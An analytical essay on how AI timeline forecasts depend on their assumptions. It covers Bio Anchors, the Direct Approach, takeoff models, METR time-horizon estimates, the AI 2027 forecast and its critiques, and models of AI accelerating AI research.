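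The scaling exponent α has also changed, and people disagreed about whether the change makes the date earlier or later. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the "Chinchilla" result that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes α 1 instead of 0.8. If the two rules agree at the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), the new one requires about four times as much data at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra's method bases the model's size on the brain, so the extra data makes the date later. Several readers of her 2022 update found this perverse, because developers had just learned to get better models from the same compute, which ought to make the date earlier. Both conclusions follow from their premises, since Cotra's method holds the model's size constant and these readers held its performance constant. A better estimate of α could not settle the disagreement, because the choice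 of what to hold constant is a structural assumption.

### How Cotra's own forecast moved

In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. By August 2022 she had raised that to 35%, with a median of about 2040 and a 60% chance by 2050. The first reason she listed was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She had come to think that AI able to automate most of machine-learning research would be enough, because it could then speed up the development of everything else. Data on growth rates played a small part in the change.

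With the lower threshold, a model can be smaller and can probably learn from shorter horizons, because it has to automate only one field instead of all of them. In 2020 she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently, and that training this ability might take a long horizon. By 2022 she expected programming models without that ability to accelerate AI research first. She also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models, with a horizon of about 1 second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor. This shortens the horizon by 1.5 orders of magnitude, equivalent to three years at half an order of magnitude a year.

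She also corrected one measured input, the number of operations a dollar bought in 2020. Her original figure was too low by a factor of nearly 10, and correcting it moves the date about two years earlier at the same pace.

She has since given an even earlier median of 2031 or 2032, though for a less demanding milestone than transformative AI. Now at METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering that year already felt "much too conservative".

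### The case against biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method, in a dispute that Alexander (2022) describes at length in *Biological Anchors*. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much an AI will need, because the two use it so differently. He also expected new paradigms to overturn any calculation that assumes AI methods will stay as they were in 2020. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but a trend in engine prices would not have shown when that would change.

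When pressed for something more specific, he offered a rough anchor of his own. According to Alexander's essay, he said that an earlier forecaster, Hans Moravec, had gone wrong by leaving out training, and that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. New paradigms would move AI from evolution towards childhood, reducing the compute it needs for training. Cotra's estimates for the two are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so this anchor hardly narrows down the date, though it does give the direction of change.

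Part of the reply is that Cotra never claimed AI had to arrive by her route. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, and Epoch AI's guide describes the date at which it becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound". If someone finds a better method, the date is earlier. Yudkowsky argued similarly that AI should be expected before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something else before then. In 2026, Alexander judged that deep learning had succeeded quickly, and he saw no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted.

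A comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 post announcing the report, defends the framework on the grounds that it assumes very little. Someone who believes that data rather than compute is the bottleneck can enter a higher compute requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with a trend in data. This is true, and it makes the framework useful for organising a disagreement, but it also means that the framework provides little information until someone supplies the requirement.

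*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that estimating the compute advanced AI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised Cotra's model, improved it mainly by discarding the anchors and using his own estimate of the compute required.

Alexander defends the average of the anchors. He argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, though he adds that this may have been good luck. The average is hard to test because nobody has trained a transformative model and learned how much compute it took. Alexander reports that a successor to Bio Anchors gives a date of about 2030 with updated growth rates, in line with what forecasters expected in early 2026. But agreement with current opinion is weak evidence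 for a compute threshold that no one has reached.

### Would a sensitivity analysis have caught the error?

Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that a seemingly complicated model depended on just one or two inputs. He pointed mainly to Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, because if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Alexander agrees that one or two inputs determine the result but thinks Nostalgebraist picked the wrong one. Nostalgebraist had mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost in passing, as a further reason for doubt.

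Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single numbers for the price and algorithmic trends. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions for both trends would have shown algorithmic progress to be crucial.

Whether a sensitivity analysis would have caught the error depends on the distribution it used for algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used her own stated range, in which compute requirements halve every two to three years, the medium-horizon date would have varied only between 2042 and 2045. The short-horizon and long-horizon dates are 13 years apart, so a tornado chart would have shown algorithmic progress as one of the shorter bars. The analysis would have caught the error only if her range had extended to a halving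 every seven or eight months, about twice as fast as in the paper she relied on. She had remarked that she had hardly researched the subject, which was a good reason to widen the range and could have exposed the problem beforehand.

### The Direct Approach

*Now this is forecasting* explains that Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses observed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, instead of Cotra's analogy to the brain as a proxy for performance. The threshold is reached when an expert judge cannot distinguish a language model's writing from a human's over a passage of a chosen length, such as a scientific paper.

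The derivation is short. A language model predicts each next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) a little worse than a perfect predictor would. Call the average shortfall per word g. A judge who reads the model's output gathers evidence at the rate g, so the number of words he needs before he can recognise a machine is proportional to 1 ÷ g. According to the scaling laws, g falls as a power of training compute C:

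g ∝ C^(−b)

A model can pass for human over n words only if g is at most some constant divided by n, so the required compute is proportional to n^(1/b).

Since b is small, 1/b is large, and the result is extremely sensitive to both n and b. DeepMind's Chinchilla fit implies a b of about 0.154, so a passage ten times longer takes 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI researchers later refitted the same data and got values that imply a b of about 0.18, which lowers the increase to 5.6 orders. For a passage a thousand times longer, these two competent analyses differ by 2.8 orders of magnitude, or nearly three years of compute growth at one order a year.

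The modeler also has to choose how skilled the judge is. People are worse at spotting a machine than a statistically perfect judge would be. If they need ten times as many words, the required compute falls by the same 5.6 to 6.5 orders of magnitude. In Bio Anchors, a tenfold change in horizon length changes the required compute by only one order of magnitude. The Direct Approach replaces an analogy with measurements, but its answer is far more sensitive to the chosen passage length and judge skill than the Bio Anchors answer is to horizon length.

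### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In his Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do only some cognitive tasks already speeds up research and attracts investment. Davidson specifies how much effective compute is needed for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, and how much for AI that can readily perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was that the first amount is 10,000 times the second. With his original settings, the economy reaches full automation around 2040.

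Crox (2025), in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, reran the model with newer inputs, first one at a time and then together, so the rerun is an unusually clear sensitivity test.

| Change to the original settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| Full automation takes 2 × 10³² effective operations instead of 10³⁶ | 2032 |
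| Both | late 2028 |

Changing the training compute requirement moves the date most, by about eight years, compared with five or six for the growth rate of effective compute. Changing both moves it by 11 or 12 years. This is less than the sum because each order of magnitude cut from the requirement brings the date forward by less when effective compute is growing quickly.

The growth rate is now based on records, but the compute requirement still rests on assumptions. Crox lowered the requirement by assuming that AI systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective operations, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. He combined this with Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground empirically, but using 1% instead raises the requirement to 5 × 10³², which delays the date by less than five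 months at the new growth rate.

The six orders of magnitude matter more. Crox cut them to 4.5 in his aggressive scenario, which alone brings the date forward by well over a year. Davidson's own cases for the step from 20% to 100% ranged from about one order of magnitude to about eight, a difference of six or seven years even at the new rate and more than 17 at the old one. After allowing for slower growth in spending and other uncertainties, Crox got a mean of 2030 and a conservative case of 2035. Davidson's 2040 date comes from the model's original settings, and his later work concerns how fast AI could improve its own software.

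GATE, Epoch AI's model of investment and automation, gives 2034 at its median parameter values. The effective compute required for full automation is also a free parameter in GATE. It probably affects the date more than any other input, since each extra order of magnitude adds about a year at recent growth rates and informed people disagree about the requirement by several orders of magnitude. The growth rate, by contrast, is partly an output of the model, because investors spend more when they expect automation to be profitable. Raising the requirement may therefore delay the date both because more compute is needed and because more distant returns attract less investment.

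## How far does a forecast from task length depend on its threshold and its curve?

Task-length forecasts start from METR's time horizons rather than an assumed compute requirement. These provide the present level and past growth, but the forecaster still has to choose the horizon at which AI could replace programmers and the shape of the curve that leads there.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

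In a March 2026 note on its own method, METR sets out the formula it fits to each AI's results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half. The slope β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

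h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6, so halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The tenfold gap between the two horizons is 3.4 doublings, which take about a year at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. A forecaster who compares a 50% horizon with a threshold meant for 80% will therefore get a date about a year too early.

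The March estimates were based on about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI usually attempted every task eight times. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who completed it, or a researcher's estimate if nobody did. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. No task in the suite took longer than 30 hours.

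METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often by a factor of two in either direction. The error can be larger for the best models. Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks hard enough to find its upper limit.

The horizon also depends on which curve is fitted. When METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold and the 80% horizon twofold. Under the standard curve, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures there flatten the slope and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

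About 15% of the tasks are public, so they could have been in an AI's training data. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, while most other models' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop instead reflects how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

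The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if the error in its measured length is upward. This inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%.

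### Errors in level and errors in slope

These errors have little effect on a forecast date. If the estimate of the present horizon is twice the true value, the waiting-time formula leaves out exactly one doubling. The table shows METR's figures as delays, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | a factor of 2 either way | 3.6 months either way |
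| Choice of curve (Opus 4.6) | about 1.5-fold | about 2 months |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 2.7 months later |
| Noise in task lengths (Opus 4.6) | 25 to 40% lower | 1.5 to 2.7 months later |

An error in the slope compounds over time. If the true doubling time is 20% longer than the forecaster thinks, the predicted horizon will be about 1.5 times too high after one year and about 7 times too high after five. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one of 20,000 hours (ten years of work) takes nine doublings, which would take 32 months at the recent pace but 63 months at the 2019 to 2025 average doubling time of 7 months.

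The slope is also the better-measured of the two. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth between them.

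Errors that grow with task length matter most to a forecast because they distort the slope of the trend. Most of the corrections in METR's note are of this kind and lower the newest models' 50% horizons the most. For example, a horizon that appears to have doubled six times in two years has a doubling time of four months. If the last measurement should be 40% lower, the horizon doubled only 5.3 times, and the doubling time is closer to 4.6 months. A line fitted through many models would change less. ErnestScribbler raises another possible error of this kind, which he could not test: METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would finish sooner, which would make long tasks look too short and growth look too slow.

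*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Rapid growth through the easier range could look like accelerating progress when it only reflects the choice to measure ability in human time.

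*How to game the METR plot* recovers the same exponential trend from each AI's overall score, the list of task lengths and one fixed slope for every AI, without any record of which tasks the AIs solved. This is consistent with METR's own tests, in which a version of its model with a single shared slope predicted held-out results best. The trend is real, but it carries little information beyond the steady rise in test scores. A forecaster who extends it to year-long tasks has to assume that those scores will keep the same relation to the time humans take on tasks.

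In METR's latest assessment, from November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues write in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". They added much longer tasks, but the human times for tasks of that length are mostly estimates, which are noisier than recorded times. They also added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AIs had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, so the current horizon of about a work week applies to that sort of work. Choosing a threshold for a forecast therefore involves estimating how much longer the horizon must be before AI can do the rest of a programmer's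 job.

### An eightyfold disagreement about the threshold

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It extends the horizon to a threshold, adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap, and then shortens the total time to account for AI's help with the research.

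Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic set a threshold with a median of 1.5 months of human work, and Eli Lifland set one with a median of 10 years, which is 80 times as long, or 6.3 doublings. Lifland set his higher to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, which are tidier than real projects.

The threshold should be one of the most important inputs if growth is exponential, but it matters much less if growth is superexponential. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is eighty times Jurkovic's. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73 (leaving out the adjustments for cost and for AI's help). If each doubling after the first is instead 10% shorter than the last, the horizon reaches them in 29 and 37 months, which narrows the gap from 28 months to eight. The forecasters gave about half the probability to exponential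 growth and 40 to 45% to the superexponential curve.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The *AI 2027* forecast described this curve in words. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) turned the description into an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the most detailed criticism of the forecast.

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on, and the first n of them take

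t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] ÷ α

Rearranging gives (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − αt/T₀. Taking logarithms gives the number of doublings by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) ÷ ln(1 − α)

The horizon is the starting value doubled n times, H₀ × 2ⁿ, which becomes

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative because ln(1 − α) is negative, so the horizon goes to infinity as t approaches T₀/α and the bracket shrinks to zero. With *AI 2027*'s values of T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the formula is H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

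| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years of work |
| 42 | 1 month of work | 6,800 years of work |
| 45 | 1.5 months of work | infinite |

The two curves stay within a factor of two of each other for the first year and a half. That is METR's usual margin of error for a single model, so measurements could hardly tell the curves apart during that time. By the end of it, the steeper curve is less than a year from Jurkovic's threshold.

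The curve becomes infinite T₀/α months after the start, so that date depends only on the first doubling time (T₀) and the rate at which doublings shorten (α), not on the starting horizon or the threshold. The original version fixed α at 10%, with no uncertainty. The forecasters gave T₀ an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which corresponds to a date 25 to 90 months after the start. The next table shows how the date changes with α when T₀ is 4.5 months.

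| Change from one doubling to the next | Months to 1.5 months of work | Months to 10 years of work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | 96 |
| No change | 45 | 73 | 28 |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 15 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 8 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 4 |
| 20% shorter | 20 | 22 | 2 |

Under Lifland's demanding threshold, changing only α can give a wait of under two years or one of 14 years. As in the toy model, the shape of the curve determines both the date and whether the threshold matters. Lifland's updated version from June 2025 did include uncertainty in α.

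### What titotal tested, and what the forecasters conceded

titotal's essay describes a test by a Reddit user, who ran the forecasters' simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An AI with that horizon could do nothing at all, yet the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with other curves responded to the change. The most likely date stayed early because the superexponential formula makes later doublings take almost no time. On that curve, the 36 extra doublings delay Lifland's threshold only from 37 months to just under 45.

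Lifland and his colleagues replied that the test changes one input when it should change two. They think the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. An AI at 15 nanoseconds would be at a much earlier point on the same curve, where doublings are slow. On their curve, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 159 years.

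This is a good reply to the charge that the curve is absurd, but on this curve the forecast still depends almost entirely on T₀ and α. The forecasters estimated the doubling time, T₀, from a few recent models and chose α by judgement.

A harder problem for the forecast is that the data don't determine which curve to use. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points: a superexponential, with a best-fitting α of 8.4%, and an exponential with a gently rising growth rate, which he called "quadexp". The two fit almost equally well, and both fit better than the curves in the *AI 2027* forecast. By 2030, the superexponential gives an infinite time horizon, while quadexp gives a time horizon of a few months.

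Lifland conceded that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary" and that the forecast should ideally have included uncertainty about it. He still thought that, if growth is superexponential, quadexp is less plausible than his own curve. He and his colleagues later tried other functions but found no better one that was as simple.

titotal then drew six curves, each of which fits the data if one accepts a plausible argument for ignoring some of the points. He endorsed none of them.

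| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

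Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves fit the data. The first two curves were too fast, since the best public models of November 2026 had a 50% horizon of only about a work week. The remaining curves still give dates ranging from 2027 to never, so narrowing the forecast requires a reason other than fit to prefer one curve.

The forecasters conceded several other points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He had run the model backwards and found that it implied a research speed-up factor of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. The cause was a bug in how the model interpolated between the present speed-up of 1.1 and the 8.5 expected from a superhuman coder. At the halfway point, the code gave the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) and then add the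 1 back, which gives 1.87. Fixing the bug made his median forecast date nine months later.

All the fixes and improvements together, including some from another critic, moved Lifland's median in this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland's group regards this as a normal correction and still considers 2027 a serious possibility. Both judgments are fair, but a few months of outside checking almost doubled the median wait, measured from publication, so the median was much less certain than the forecast's charts suggested.

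The forecasters also admitted that a widely shared graph of the time horizon did not come from the model. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and because of a coding error the plotted line matched neither figure. They point out that the line was above the model's typical path in 2025, so new results that fell on it would have looked even more favourable compared with the real forecast.

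titotal had to correct himself as well. The second and more elaborate *AI 2027* method begins with the date at which AI reaches the level of the best human on RE-Bench. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but he found that the simulation took its dates from the forecasters' own estimates instead. He called this a falsehood and said that the write-up had left the estimates out. They were in one of its tables, and he apologised and withdrew the word, though he still thought that the write-up gave readers the wrong impression. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted trend by judgement, agreed that the text should have been clearer, and dropped RE-Bench from the next model.

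### Reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth

Since the data don't settle the curve's shape, the case for a superexponential curve rests on four arguments. After an exchange with titotal, the *AI 2027* forecasters removed one and agreed that another is weak evidence. The one they removed was that companies were releasing models sooner after training, which tilted the trend towards acceleration. titotal showed that shorter delays instead mean growth was slower than the release dates suggest. If older models waited seven months for release and newer ones wait one, the progress between them took longer than the gap between their releases. The weak evidence is the faster doubling of 2024 and 2025, which could equally be a one-off gain or a shift to a new, steady pace.

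The third argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that is good at those skills on one long project should be good at them on a longer one. With α at 10%, the step from one week to one year should be about half as hard as the step from one hour to one week. titotal doubts this even for people. He thinks an amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. It should be even less true of language models, because they learn from examples and long projects leave far fewer of them.

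The fourth argument is the only one that supports a curve that becomes infinite. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would succeed at least 80% of the time at any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. In the original write-up, the forecasters mentioned this argument but didn't fully endorse it, because METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, and even people succeed less often as tasks get longer. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable. He first wrote that even a thousand-year horizon would require a superintelligence, then softened this to "an extremely powerful AI" after readers pointed out that some existing software has taken a thousand person-years to develop.

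Much of this disagreement arises because "time horizon" has two meanings. If it measures a task's intrinsic difficulty, an infinite horizon makes no sense, because some task will always be too hard. Lifland and his colleagues define it relative to people, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do the tasks people can do, however long those take. Their argument is sound on that definition, and it led them to say they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

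But the argument shows only that growth must speed up eventually, and the forecast depends heavily on when. Lifland's intuition, from his coding experience, is that substantial acceleration begins at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his estimates implied for the formula, he concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. If every doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month of work, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a ten-year horizon arrives in about 65 months, compared with 73 under the exponential and 37 under the original curve. The acceleration would come too late to noticeably change the forecast for Jurkovic's threshold.

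Lifland's June 2025 update allowed for such delays. It gave about a 90% chance that growth eventually becomes superexponential, and it drew the starting point at random. titotal objected that this was a strange shape to assume. Lifland answered that the argument from skills gets stronger as horizons get longer, so one should expect a late start. He also reported that even without built-in superexponential growth, the updated model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

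### The same parameter in the later model

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model in December 2025. The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. It also has an explicit parameter for the shape of the curve, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". This is the ratio of the effective compute (in orders of magnitude) needed for each doubling to the amount needed for the previous one. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and lower values give superexponential growth. The original forecast's 10% corresponds to 0.9, and Lifland's new median was 0.92.

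With Kokotajlo's settings, the new model gave 2029 for the Automated Coder. Switching only the curve to a pure exponential gave 2034. When he combined the exponential with the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date was 2030. A forecaster can therefore reach roughly the same date by assuming either a longer doubling time that shrinks or a shorter one that stays constant. Kokotajlo added that he wasn't sure he should hold his other settings fixed, because changing the curve may also require rethinking what a given horizon means, and therefore the threshold.

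Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's simpler model, found that the growth factor alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a wider range. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the factor precisely, so he left the factor out of his model.

The threshold has had a much smaller effect. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three years to one, which removed only 1.6 doublings, or less than six months at the recent pace. He had written in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if good data existed, and by August 2026 he was doing so. Extrapolating uplift avoids having to guess what length of task corresponds to a programmer's whole job, but it still requires a threshold and a curve, and the record for judging the curve is much shorter.

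## What happens to the forecast when AI speeds up AI research?

Extending a steady trend in time horizon or coding uplift leaves out AI's effect on the pace of AI research. Once AI does some of the work at AI companies, research speeds up, better AI arrives sooner, and the better AI does more of the work. But each improvement in algorithms tends to take more research than the last. A model of this feedback loop needs a number for each effect, and nobody has measured either well.

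### The loop in two equations

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters. One equation gives the rate at which software improves, and the other gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × ln(C × S ÷ E))

S is software efficiency, the gain from better algorithms, and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of tasks AI can do. C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to its time-horizon data.

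Better AI speeds up AI research by raising f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that only the human tasks limit the pace of research. If AI can do half the tasks, the researchers all move to the other half, and each remaining task gets twice as much labour. The model therefore divides labour, L, by 1 − f.

The parameter β sets how strongly returns to research diminish. Dividing the first equation by S shows that software's growth rate is the research effort multiplied by S^(−β), so the same effort produces slower growth as software gets better. Suppose software is improving fivefold a year and AI permanently doubles the research effort. With no diminishing returns (β = 0), software would then improve 25-fold a year. With β at 0.5, growth would jump to 25-fold a year but then fall back towards fivefold. Software would end up about four times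 better than it would have been without the doubling, a lead of ten months. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1, which gives a lead of 17 months at 0.3 and five months at 1.

The parameter v, which Kwa calls automation velocity, sets how much extra automation a gain in effective compute brings. Its effect is easier to see if the second equation is rewritten as odds:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute at the low end of that range and a 67-fold increase at the high end. He assumes that AI could do 25 to 50% of AI research in January 2026. Going from the middle of that range to 99% takes a 2,000-fold increase in effective compute with the lowest value of 1/v and a two-billion-fold increase with the highest. If effective compute kept growing at its starting rate of thirteenfold a year, the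 smaller increase would take three years and the larger more than eight.

The model's median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032. Kwa's sensitivity plot shows how this date changes with each parameter while the others are still drawn from their ranges. Higher β and higher 1/v delay the date most, and the other parameters have modest effects. But a β of 0.9 moves the date only to 2034, and it reaches 2036 only when 1/v exceeds 3.6. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

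With every input at the middle of its range, the equations give 99% automation in early 2033. If AI's contribution to research labour is frozen at its January 2026 level and everything else stays the same, that date moves back by only about nine months. The feedback from AI to research is weak because α is only about 0.2 at those settings, so ten times as much research labour makes research only 1.6 times as fast. Most of the progress comes from growth in compute, which is an assumption of the model.

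Kwa's model assumes that AI never automates everything, that its work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of human work on another, and that its abilities never grow superexponentially. He considers these assumptions conservative. His formula also lets unlimited compute produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which makes the model less conservative. A member of the AI Futures Project objected that the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output.

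### A model with 33 parameters

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, on which Kwa based his own, has 33 parameters. It separates two skills that Kwa treats as one. Coding lets a company run experiments faster, while research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies the two:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

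Throughput depends on coding labour and compute for experiments, and a shortage of either limits it. This restricts how much an Automated Coder can speed up progress, but the limit is hard to estimate. The group's 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour ran from 2 times to about 200 times.

After the Automated Coder, the next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research and development without people. Its taste matches that of the best human researcher. Whether progress then keeps accelerating without more compute depends on a race between taste and diminishing returns. Suppose taste rises as S^m. Research effort then rises as S^m too, and software's growth rate changes as S^(m − β). For taste to double, S has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m), so each doubling of taste takes

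2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. If m is greater than β, the doublings get shorter and progress runs away until it nears physical limits. If m is smaller, they get longer.

Eli Lifland's median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But m would only have to be 27% higher for the doublings to stop getting longer, and his uncertainty was much wider than that. The doublings got shorter in 38% of his simulations. The takeoff model published with *AI 2027* had fixed β/m at about 0.7, which assumes that doublings get shorter.

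In the group's own sensitivity analysis, the inputs that matter most differ by stage of the forecast. The time until an Automated Coder arrives depends mainly on the shape of the time-horizon curve, its current doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder needs. The time from then to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves, though several other inputs could extend it beyond six and a half years.

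Inputs that affect when the Automated Coder arrives also affect how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. Kwa noticed that making time horizons grow exponentially instead of superexponentially lengthened this second period from 2.7 years to more than four, although the curve should only matter before the Automated Coder. One of the group suspected that the later start caused this, since compute in the model grows more slowly by then. To check, he delayed the Automated Coder to about the start of 2040, once by changing the curve and once by raising the doubling time to 9.5 months. Superintelligence followed four years and two months later in both cases. A tornado chart for the second period would show both inputs as important, but only because they change when it starts.

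### Where a five-year shift came from

With Lifland's median parameters and a superexponential time horizon, the earlier *AI 2027* model put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December model put it in December 2031, nearly five years later. The group broke down this difference as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
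| Compute for experiments counts as an input to research | about 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |

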